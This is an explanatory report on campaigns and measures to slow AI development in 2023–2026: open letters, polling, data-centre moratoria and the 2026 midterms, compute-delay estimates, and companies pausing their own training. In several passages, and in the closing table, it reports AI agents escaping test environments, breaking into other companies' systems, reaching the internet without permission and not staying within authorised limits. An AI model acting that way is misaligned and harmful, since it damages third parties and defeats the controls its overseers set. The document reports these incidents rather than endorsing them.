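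Google had a large team working on neural networks before OpenAI existed, and computing was getting cheaper for everyone, so somebody would probably have built large language models without any of these people. The warnings more likely affected how soon the race began and how many companies joined it. Even that could matter a lot. In the earlier example, where each independent developer succeeds at a rate of 10% a year, going from one developer to three cuts the average wait from ten years to just over three.

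### March 2023: a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit co-founded by Tallinn that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. FLI explained a few days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that the letter did not call for anyone to withdraw existing products or give up other research.

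More than 30,000 people signed the "pause AI" letter. MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023) lists among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month the letter was published.

A year later, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), admitted in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and, if anything, had sped up. Google said in May 2023 that it was training its Gemini models, meant to compete with GPT-4. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so his company may have come close to doing what the signatories asked, but for its own reasons. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months either, but that was mostly because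 large models take a long time to train and test, and it should not be counted as a delay caused by the letter.

Governments did more than companies. Aguirre lists three results from the following year:

- President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.
- Britain held the first global summit on AI safety, where 28 countries promised to cooperate.
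- The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act.

These three measures had other causes besides the letter. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and millions of people had been using ChatGPT for months before the letter appeared, so politicians had their own reasons to pay attention. The debate had more influence on the summit. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that AI might cause human extinction, and within weeks the British government announced that it would host the meeting. None of the measures required anyone to stop training AI systems, and President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

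### October 2025: a prohibition with conditions

FLI's second letter was much shorter and concerned a more distant technology. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". By contrast, the pause proposed in 2023 would have ended after a fixed period whatever the public thought, although its signatories had objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders.

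The signatories came from a much wider range of backgrounds than before. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, alongside Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once President Obama's national security adviser. Five Nobel laureates also signed, as did a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope, two evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Leaders of the main AI companies did not sign.

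Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was only a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". But scientists might never agree that superintelligence is safe, which would make the prohibition permanent. The signatories also did not say how to measure public consent, or in which countries.

A year later no major government had adopted the prohibition, and the companies were still competing to build more capable models. FLI had turned to ordinary politics, announcing a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules in February 2026. In March a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups agreed on shared principles. The campaigners could now show elected officials that the cause had support across parties, which helps in a legislature but does not constrain companies.

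### July 2026: the employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies published the third letter, a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

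The signatories asked for the ability to slow down if it became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for a stop or even a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Their reason was the conditional version of the inevitability argument, that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

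According to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories include Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Hardly anyone from Musk's AI company seems to have signed. Thezvi quotes an observer who compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. By that count, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, both of which are almost twice Anthropic's size. The share across the three companies was about 4%.

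These shares are rough, and senior scientists signed at a higher rate than the rest. We can't tell what the other 96% thought. Some will have disagreed, some will have been wary of signing anything about their employer, and some were probably busy.

Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, found the letter's wording far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising better commutes. Thezvi replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. That is probably why so many senior people signed, but it also means that the number of signatures doesn't show how many of them would support an actual slowdown.

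Unlike Paul Berg's group in 1974, the AI employees did not ask for an immediate halt or give up any of their own work. Berg's group only had to persuade other scientists, most of whom depended on public funding, while an AI company that holds back has to answer to investors and may lose customers to a competitor.

The timing also makes it hard to separate the letter's influence from that of other events. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Eleven years after he told Musk that nobody could stop AI, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society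 time to adapt.

The employees' letter is too recent for a full year's results. Trump, whose government would have to lead the effort, has resisted slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, wrote their own letter (New York State Assembly, 2026). The employees had asked the government to arrange coordination, but these legislators called on the laboratories themselves to work together, saying that coordinated efforts to set the pace of development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

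### What the polls found

Campaigners often say the public is on their side. In September 2023 YouGov polled 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours stricter rules. Vox reported that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. AI has changed a lot since then, and most respondents had probably not used it much at the time.

In 2026 several news organisations commissioned their own polls. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported one by YouGov, and the Ukrainian site irtafax (2026) summarised a six-country survey by Public First for Politico.

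| Poll | When | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Most want to slow AI down but not stop it, and to stay ahead of China |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the US | Pause more powerful AI 45–51%, carry on 31–40% |

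The polls all lean in the same direction. In the AP-NORC poll, people who thought AI was moving too fast outnumbered those who thought it too slow by eight to one, a gap far too wide for sampling error to explain. But the percentages differ a great deal between polls, and we can't infer from most of them how many people would support any particular law.

### Why the answers move around

Small changes in the wording of a poll question can have large effects on the answers. In an American experiment published in 1941, the pollster Donald Rugg asked one group whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy and another whether it should allow them. He found that 46% of the first group would forbid the speeches, while 62% of the second would not allow them, although forbidding and not allowing mean the same thing in practice. People seem to find "forbid" harsher. Similarly,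 someone who says AI is moving too fast may still oppose a "ban" on it.

FLI's own poll, released with the October 2025 letter, found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. It is hard to disagree with that statement without seeming to favor uncontrollable superintelligence. Only 5% supported the current state of unregulated development, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, claimed on this basis that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% included people who wanted some regulation and no halt, and people who weren't sure.

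Some respondents have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in Cincinnati about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave a view. Superintelligence doesn't exist either, and people asked about it may picture anything from a better chatbot to the Terminator, which one truck driver mentioned to the Associated Press.

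Answers also depend on what people think they would have to give up. AIPI worded the argument that America must beat China in five ways, and majorities rejected it every time. In one version, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful models could become even if American companies might fall behind. Yet in the 2026 CBS poll, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Opinion may have shifted over three years, but the questions differ too much to show it. AIPI asked people to weigh the danger of AI against the race with China. CBS found majorities both for slowing down and for staying ahead, but did not make respondents say which should come first.

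The Politico survey came closer to offering a real choice. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 44% favoured a pause and 40% wanted to carry on. On a separate question, nearly half said the United States should not fall behind in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. The voters who favoured a pause and those who did not want to fall behind could be entirely different people, because each group is less than half of the total. More likely, some people agree with whichever concern the pollster has just mentioned.

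Even people who see a risk that AI will destroy humanity do not all support a pause. Between 55% and 65% of respondents in the six countries thought this risk was at least moderate, but support for a pause was around ten points lower.

### Caring enough to act

The AP-NORC results also show why a majority of 64% may worry politicians less than expected. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roughly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also rated economic growth as highly important. People can rate every goal as important in a poll, but they have to choose one candidate when they vote. Many Americans who liked the idea of a nuclear freeze still voted for Reagan, who opposed it.

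Even voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to vote for. About four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle it better. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but people can disapprove of a president's AI policy and still support him for other reasons. CBS found that views on AI do not closely follow party or age. AP-NORC did find that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans say AI is developing too fast, but this gap is small by the standards of American politics. Such broad agreement makes a law easier to pass once somebody takes it up, but it also means that neither party has much to gain from a fight over the issue.

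Some people think their opinion makes no difference. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, worried that automated trucks would take his job, but said he could do nothing to control AI and that "it's going to evolve". Many readers who commented on an online poll for Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* felt the same. A voter who accepts the inevitability claim has little reason to write to a senator about superintelligence. Nobody seems to have measured how many people stay quiet for this reason.

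The Live Science poll is nearly worthless as a measure of public opinion. Of the 1,787 readers who responded, 46% wanted to stop AI development now and 30% wanted to delay it. They chose to take part after reading about whether AI might endanger humanity, on a website for people interested in science, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 2.3 percentage points, does not apply. No formula can correct for this self-selection, and a larger sample would not have helped. In 1936 the magazine Literary Digest received more than two million replies to a presidential poll and predicted a comfortable win for Alf Landon, who carried only two states. The 46% matches some of the figures in the Politico survey, but the Live Science readers were answering a different question.

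### Whether majorities get their way

Political scientists have spent decades testing whether governments do what the public wants. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro identified 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked what happened to policy afterwards. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and stayed the same in about a third. When policy did change, it therefore matched the direction of opinion about two-thirds of the time. Matches were more common when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent.

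Paul Burstein (2003) reached a similarly hopeful result in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, a review of 30 studies. About three-quarters of the estimated effects showed opinion influencing policy, and again the influence was stronger on salient issues. But he warned that researchers mostly study issues pollsters ask about, which tend to be the ones people already care about. Superintelligence was not such an issue in 2023 and may only now be becoming one.

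Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. Once they allowed for the views of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect on whether a change was adopted. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time.

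Critics have attacked the first of these findings more than the second. Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the statistical model probably underestimated ordinary people's influence, partly because their views were so close to those of the rich. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. Gilens and Page can reply that if ordinary people get their way mainly when the affluent agree with them, this may be luck rather than influence.

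For superintelligence, the dispute over the rich matters less than two points on which the evidence is fairly consistent. The first is that governments find it easier to leave things as they are. This helped Europeans who disliked genetically modified crops, because their ministers only had to withhold approval. An AI company generally doesn't need permission to train a more capable model, so development continues if governments do nothing, and people who want a halt have to get a new law passed.

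Organised interests also matter, and their position has changed. In 2023 the leading companies all opposed the call for a pause. By the summer of 2026 two of them publicly supported developing the means to slow down. Pollsters find majorities for both such a policy and a prohibition, but if Gilens and Page are right about interest groups, the former now has a much better chance, because no leading company supports a prohibition.

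### What opinion has moved so far

No AI company is known to have stopped training a model because of a poll or an open letter from outsiders. When OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, the immediate cause was the break-in by its own agents, which did more to slow a company down in a few weeks than an open letter with 30,000 signatures had done in three years. Aguirre had predicted something like this in 2024, when he compared AI with nuclear power and said that a disaster like the one at Three Mile Island would effectively shut the industry down. He was slightly wrong about the history, since American orders for reactors had collapsed before that accident, and the break-in was nothing like a meltdown.

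Public debate has had more effect on what people in power are willing to say. In 2023 the companies did not agree to a request for a six-month pause, but in 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic talked publicly about limiting the pace of development. The campaigners probably helped by making the idea familiar. However, the employees' July statement gave the approach of automated AI research as its reason and did not mention what the public wanted.

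Legislators have also responded, with summits, reporting rules and some state laws. These shape how companies develop AI and may give governments warning of trouble, but so far they have left companies free to build a superintelligence if they can.

The 2025 signatories demanded "strong public buy-in", but there is no procedure for establishing it. Austrian voters could keep a finished reactor from starting because they had a referendum and parliament acted on the result. No country has held a national vote on superintelligence, and no law obliges anyone to stop when 64% of poll respondents say AI is moving too fast.

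## Data centres and the US elections of November 2026

AI companies need many permissions to build data centres, though they need none to train more capable models in them. In 2026 this gave Americans who disliked AI, or just the data centres, something they could vote on.

To train a frontier model, a company repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside it, splitting the work among tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. This is easiest when the chips are close together, so companies build huge campuses for them. At Abilene in Texas, Oracle is building eight data centre buildings for OpenAI as part of Stargate, a $500 billion programme that President Trump announced in January 2025. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle had delivered six of them by September 2026, and that the research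 group Epoch AI estimates their capacity at 618 megawatts (MW). An advanced chip draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so those six buildings could run about 300,000 chips.

Before building on this scale, a developer usually needs:

- planning approval from a city or county
- a connection to the electricity grid, on terms that state regulators set
- a state air permit, if the campus will burn gas to make its own power
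- a state stormwater permit, before anyone clears the land

Most data centre developers expect tax breaks. Governors appoint utility regulators and have a say over those tax breaks, while local authorities keep important planning powers, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Local powers vary, and in Texas most regulation has to go through the state legislature.

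Data centres need permits, which gives their opponents the same advantage that opponents of genetically modified crops had in Europe. A project can't go ahead if an official doesn't sign.

### Texas changes course

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, was at first enthusiastic about data centres. In May 2025 he welcomed plans for a 2-gigawatt (GW) site near the small town of Lockhart, saying it would create good jobs and strengthen the grid, according to KUT's *Data center 'megasite' is coming to Lockhart* (2025). That year he also said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development".

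By June 2026, 56% of Texans in a University of Texas poll opposed building data centres in their community, and 29% supported it. FOX 7 Austin's *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act* reports that in July Governor Abbott called for a ban on data centres in rural neighbourhoods, and state agencies published rules that make developers pay for the transmission lines they need. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat running against him, asked for a moratorium until the legislature could write statewide rules.

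In August Abbott stopped the grid operator, ERCOT, from approving large new data centre connections while it audited the queue of applicants. The queue had reached 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. The state's chief utility regulator had already said that much of it would never be built, and some developers had applied for the same project at several sites. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to suspend all data centre permits until the audit was finished, according to Enerdata's *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (2026). Stopping grid connections would not have stopped every project, because data centres making up about half of the planned capacity in Texas would generate their own power, and some of those projects didn't need the grid at all.

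The halt had gaps, and Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only". Kern cites a report by two campaign groups which says that, within days, the regulator had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that one of the groups, Public Citizen, also found that the state was still issuing some permits through an automatic system, which officials then shut down.

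She beat Abbott on 3 November, the first Democrat to win the governorship in more than three decades. On 16 November, with Abbott still in office, the regulator resumed issuing permits after an eight-week pause. Abbott's order had tied the pause to ERCOT's audit, whose reports were not due until 10 December.

The first permit seems to have gone to Elon Musk's SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. SpaceX had started installing its turbines before it had the permit. In *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, Cleanview, a company that tracks such projects, counted 2.9 GW of new on-site gas plants approved within days and expected approvals for another 6 to 10 GW before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. But developers have permits for 24 GW of on-site gas plants in Texas and have built or begun only about 3 GW.

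Hinojosa has promised to stop all new approvals until the legislature protects household bills and water supplies, ends the tax incentives and gives communities a say. The legislature sits from 12 January to 31 May. Democrats will have a majority in the state House, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026), but Republicans hold the Senate by 19 to 12, so she will need a deal with them. That may be possible, because a bill filed on 12 November with the backing of a majority of the Senate would regulate cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax breaks from September 2027, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Hinojosa doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, so announcing her moratorium months ahead gave developers a reason to get approval before it starts.

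### The vote

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. They took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They also gained the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada.

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Most voters (76%) said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

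Dozens of towns and counties also voted directly on measures to restrict data centres. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures by one count, and 44 of 45 by another, which the Associated Press reports in KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Few of the votes were close, and in Alhambra, California, 82% voted for a ban. But a measure reaches the ballot only where enough people already want one, so these places were not a random sample of the country.

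Candidates and outside groups spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. The AI industry's largest political committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. The committee lost the only competitive race it entered, the Senate contest in South Carolina, where the Democrat ran advertisements calling the Republican incumbent "Data Center Darline". Public First, a committee that wants stricter rules for AI, received at least $20 million from Anthropic. One race is weak evidence of what political spending can achieve, but the industry's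 spending did not make data centres popular.

### How much data centres affected the result

The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "AI boosters" according to the magazine's own scorecard of voting records and statements. It concluded that the members most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose.

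That conclusion requires a figure Newsweek did not publish, the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Suppose that 80% of all House Republicans were boosters. If the 15 losers were a random selection, we would expect 12 of them to be boosters, and the chance of getting 13 or more would be about 40%. If only half of all House Republicans were boosters, that chance would be less than 0.5%. Newsweek gives only an average score on data centres for each party, 3.64 out of 5 for Republicans in Congress and 1.97 for Democrats, which suggests that enthusiasm was common among Republicans. Its Senate figure doesn't help either, because it reports two boosters among five defeated Republicans as 60%, when the correct figure is 40%.

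Voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party, and told pollsters that the cost of living and corruption mattered more to them than data centres. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. This is compatible with the 23% who called them "crucial" in the exit poll, where respondents could choose several issues, because in the October poll they had to pick one. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, said the election was about Trump and his economy, and called talk of a data centre election "wish-casting".

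Cato's figures for individual states show the same pattern. In Texas and Ohio, where Democrats gained Senate seats, 57% and 55% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, compared with 53% in Mississippi, where Democrats did not gain a seat.

Many people who disliked data centres voted for the party that supported them. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The best evidence that opposition to data centres helped Democrats is a survey of 1,000 adults in August, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. People who opposed data centres were more likely to say they would vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But some of them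 may have turned against data centres because Trump was promoting them, and a single survey can't distinguish this from people turning against Trump because he was promoting data centres.

Data centres probably mattered in a few races. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the cost of living, because many voters blamed them for higher electricity bills. In Ohio, where the incumbent, Jon Husted, lost, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". In Texas, Abbott lost so badly that even Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs a group critical of the AI industry, doubted that he would have won by acting sooner.

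The influence of public opinion on policy is much easier to demonstrate than its influence on who won. Abbott stopped the grid approvals three months before the vote, when his opponent was already attacking him on the subject. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley at first opposed any moratorium, then supported one after pressure from his Republican opponent. Politicians acted on what they thought voters would do, and their decisions had effects whether or not they had judged voters correctly. The Republican committee had predicted that if Husted lost and data centres were blamed, politicians across the country would take notice.

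### What states and towns had adopted by December

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused new data centres that need more than 50 MW while officials study their effects, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). At the beginning of December a stricter bill was on its way to her desk, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). Maine's legislators had passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. In October, Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits for data centres until July 2027.

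Most restrictions are local. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), which is hostile to data centres, counts more than 500 jurisdictions that had moratoria or bans before the November vote. At least 18 are Colorado cities and towns, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026). Cato says that measures ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval, and that 21 of those that passed in November were in Ohio, though other counts give 21 as the number on the ballot there. Truthout counted 11 Ohio municipalities that banned data centres and seven that only regulated them.

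Politicians' opinions have moved fastest in New Mexico. When four Democratic legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). By December the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had pledged to order a pause on her first day in office, and legislators were discussing an 18-month pause. A committee chairman who had backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, now supported the moratorium too. One of the four legislators who proposed it suspects that such new supporters want to weaken the rules that follow the moratorium.

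Elsewhere the election has produced less than its winners promised. Illinois legislators failed to agree on a data centre bill in their autumn session. The bill's sponsor said "everything" when asked what they still had to settle, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026). The governor of Washington state supports regulation and an end to tax breaks, while a coalition of more than 100 organisations there wants a pause, according to KNKX's *More regulation, end tax breaks* (2026). The incoming governors of Ohio and Georgia have pledged pauses, though Republicans still control both chambers of Ohio's legislature. Federal law is unlikely to change much while Trump can veto bills.

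Local opponents were stopping projects before any state acted. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) cites Data Center Watch's estimate that they blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion over roughly the previous year. They blocked eight projects outright in those months and delayed nine. The dollar totals overstate what opponents prevented, because they count delayed projects in full, including a $17 billion project that was waiting out a 180-day moratorium near Atlanta. Developers refused by one county can also apply in another.

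### How much capacity the pauses affect

Estimates of how much data-centre capacity the pauses could affect range from very large to trivial, depending on what they measure. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) adds up all the planned capacity in the nine states whose governors have imposed or promised a pause, and gets 158.6 GW. But much of that capacity would never have been built anyway, and the pledges mainly target projects that haven't started.

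Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates how much capacity the pauses would actually delay. The consultancy expects companies to add 121 GW between 2027 and 2030, out of 300 GW announced. If Hinojosa's moratorium lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, Rystad thinks it will delay about 3 GW, or about 7 GW if agencies are slow to restart. If the pauses last another year, the delay rises to more than 10 GW, and the country would have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Most of the delayed capacity would still come online by the end of 2030. Rystad says slow construction already delays far more capacity than the pauses do.

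Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, are more worried about 2028. About three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest states is already under construction, but most of what they expect in 2028 is not, and Texas accounts for close to 30% of it. They call a long permit freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. Even so, they had estimated in September that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW in areas with local restrictions faced any delay. Capacity under construction in the United States rose by 48% in the first half of 2026.

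Investors may slow data centre construction more than officials do, because companies can't build in any state without borrowing. The Nasdaq share index fell more than 5% by midday on the Thursday after the election, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026), though investors were also worried about the rising cost of borrowing.

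### What a shortage of computing would cost in time

A rough calculation shows how far fewer data centres might delay superintelligence. The growth rates here are assumptions chosen for illustration.

If the training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) available for the largest models grows fivefold a year, a shortage that halves it would delay developers by the time it takes to double again, which is ln 2 ÷ ln 5 years, or about five months. The longer Texas pause in Rystad's forecast would cut national capacity by about 4% at the end of 2029. If training compute fell by the same share, the delay would be about nine days at the same growth rate.

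A lasting cut in the growth rate causes more delay than a temporary pause, because the delay grows every year. At fivefold annual growth, a 25-fold increase takes two years. At threefold growth it takes 2.9 years (ln 25 ÷ ln 3), a delay of about eleven months. A 625-fold increase would take 5.9 years instead of four. People who want to slow AI down would therefore gain more from rules that permanently make data centres harder to build than from a pause that ends next autumn. Virginia, for example, will require developers who reserve grid capacity from January to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt. That could come to $1.5 billion for a 1 GW campus, which would deter a speculator but probably not OpenAI.

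The calculation leaves out improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same result from less computation. If better methods double what each unit of compute achieves every year, effective compute grows tenfold a year rather than fivefold, and halving compute delays progress by less than four months. With the same improvements, a fall from fivefold to threefold growth in compute lengthens a two-year wait by about seven months instead of eleven. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so a shortage could also slow improvements in algorithms.

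It also leaves out how companies could reallocate their remaining computing, which they use to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train their largest models. A company that devotes a fifth of its computing to its largest training run could fully offset a halving by doubling that share. It would have to turn away customers, whose payments help to buy the next chips, but a company that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept that. Five months is therefore probably nearer the upper limit than the middle of the range of delays that a one-off halving could cause.

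### Where the buildings go instead

Developers have several ways round a state moratorium, such as building in another state. About half of the capacity that Rystad expects but that nobody has started building is in states with neither a statewide pause nor a change of regulator. Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana lead this group. Morgan Stanley analysts think the new rules could divide the country into places that are open to data centres and places that aren't.

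Other companies may build abroad. After the election Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, which Cato treats as part of the same trend. Google may have planned the expansion before the vote, since such projects take many months to prepare. Days after the vote, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build overseas. Musk wrote that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now", but nobody has yet built one there on a scale close to Abilene's.

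Leakage delays projects, because a developer who moves has to find land and power again. It affects some companies more than others. OpenAI's partners are building a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where the power supplier has a permit for less than half of the electricity the site needs. Cleanview thinks the supplier will probably get a permit for the rest before Abbott leaves office, but it sees a much bigger risk for an Anthropic campus south of Dallas. A Texas freeze could therefore delay one company while a rival continues, which would change who leads the race without slowing it much.

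Many opponents would not object to that, because they are not worried about superintelligence. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment when asked to explain their view of data centres, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of water and power. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the companies behind it. Junie Joseph, who is drafting a moratorium bill in Colorado, says the concern "is not about the technology itself". Hinojosa told CNN that she doesn't hate data centres, only the way they take advantage of Texas.

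The companies have begun to respond to these demands. Two days after the election, OpenAI published a list of commitments to the communities where it builds data centres and asked for clear rules. A developer could meet most of the demands by paying for its own power lines, using less water and hiring union electricians, and still train the same models.

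## When AI companies slowed themselves down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work while opponents of data centres were trying to slow AI companies down. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

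Companies train a frontier model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practises tasks in simulated environments and the training process rewards success. A company can halt one stage and continue the other, and it can keep selling finished models throughout.

The table lists the main halts. The details for the summer come from the posts *Path to Astra* by OpenAI and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* by Anthropic. The length of the September pause comes from an OpenAI statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

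| When | What stopped | For how long | Reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Security after the Hugging Face break-in | Work on GPT-6 Astra that met stricter controls |
| Summer | Anthropic: riskier RL environments and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks | Security and alignment, after break-ins by its own models | Less risky training |
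| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had got on to the internet without permission | Safety and security work; sales of released models |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
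| November to January 2027 | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | Small-scale research; new releases |
| From 30 November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model, as an experiment | A first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement | Safety and security research |

Alignment means making a model behave as people intend.

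### What the companies did with the time

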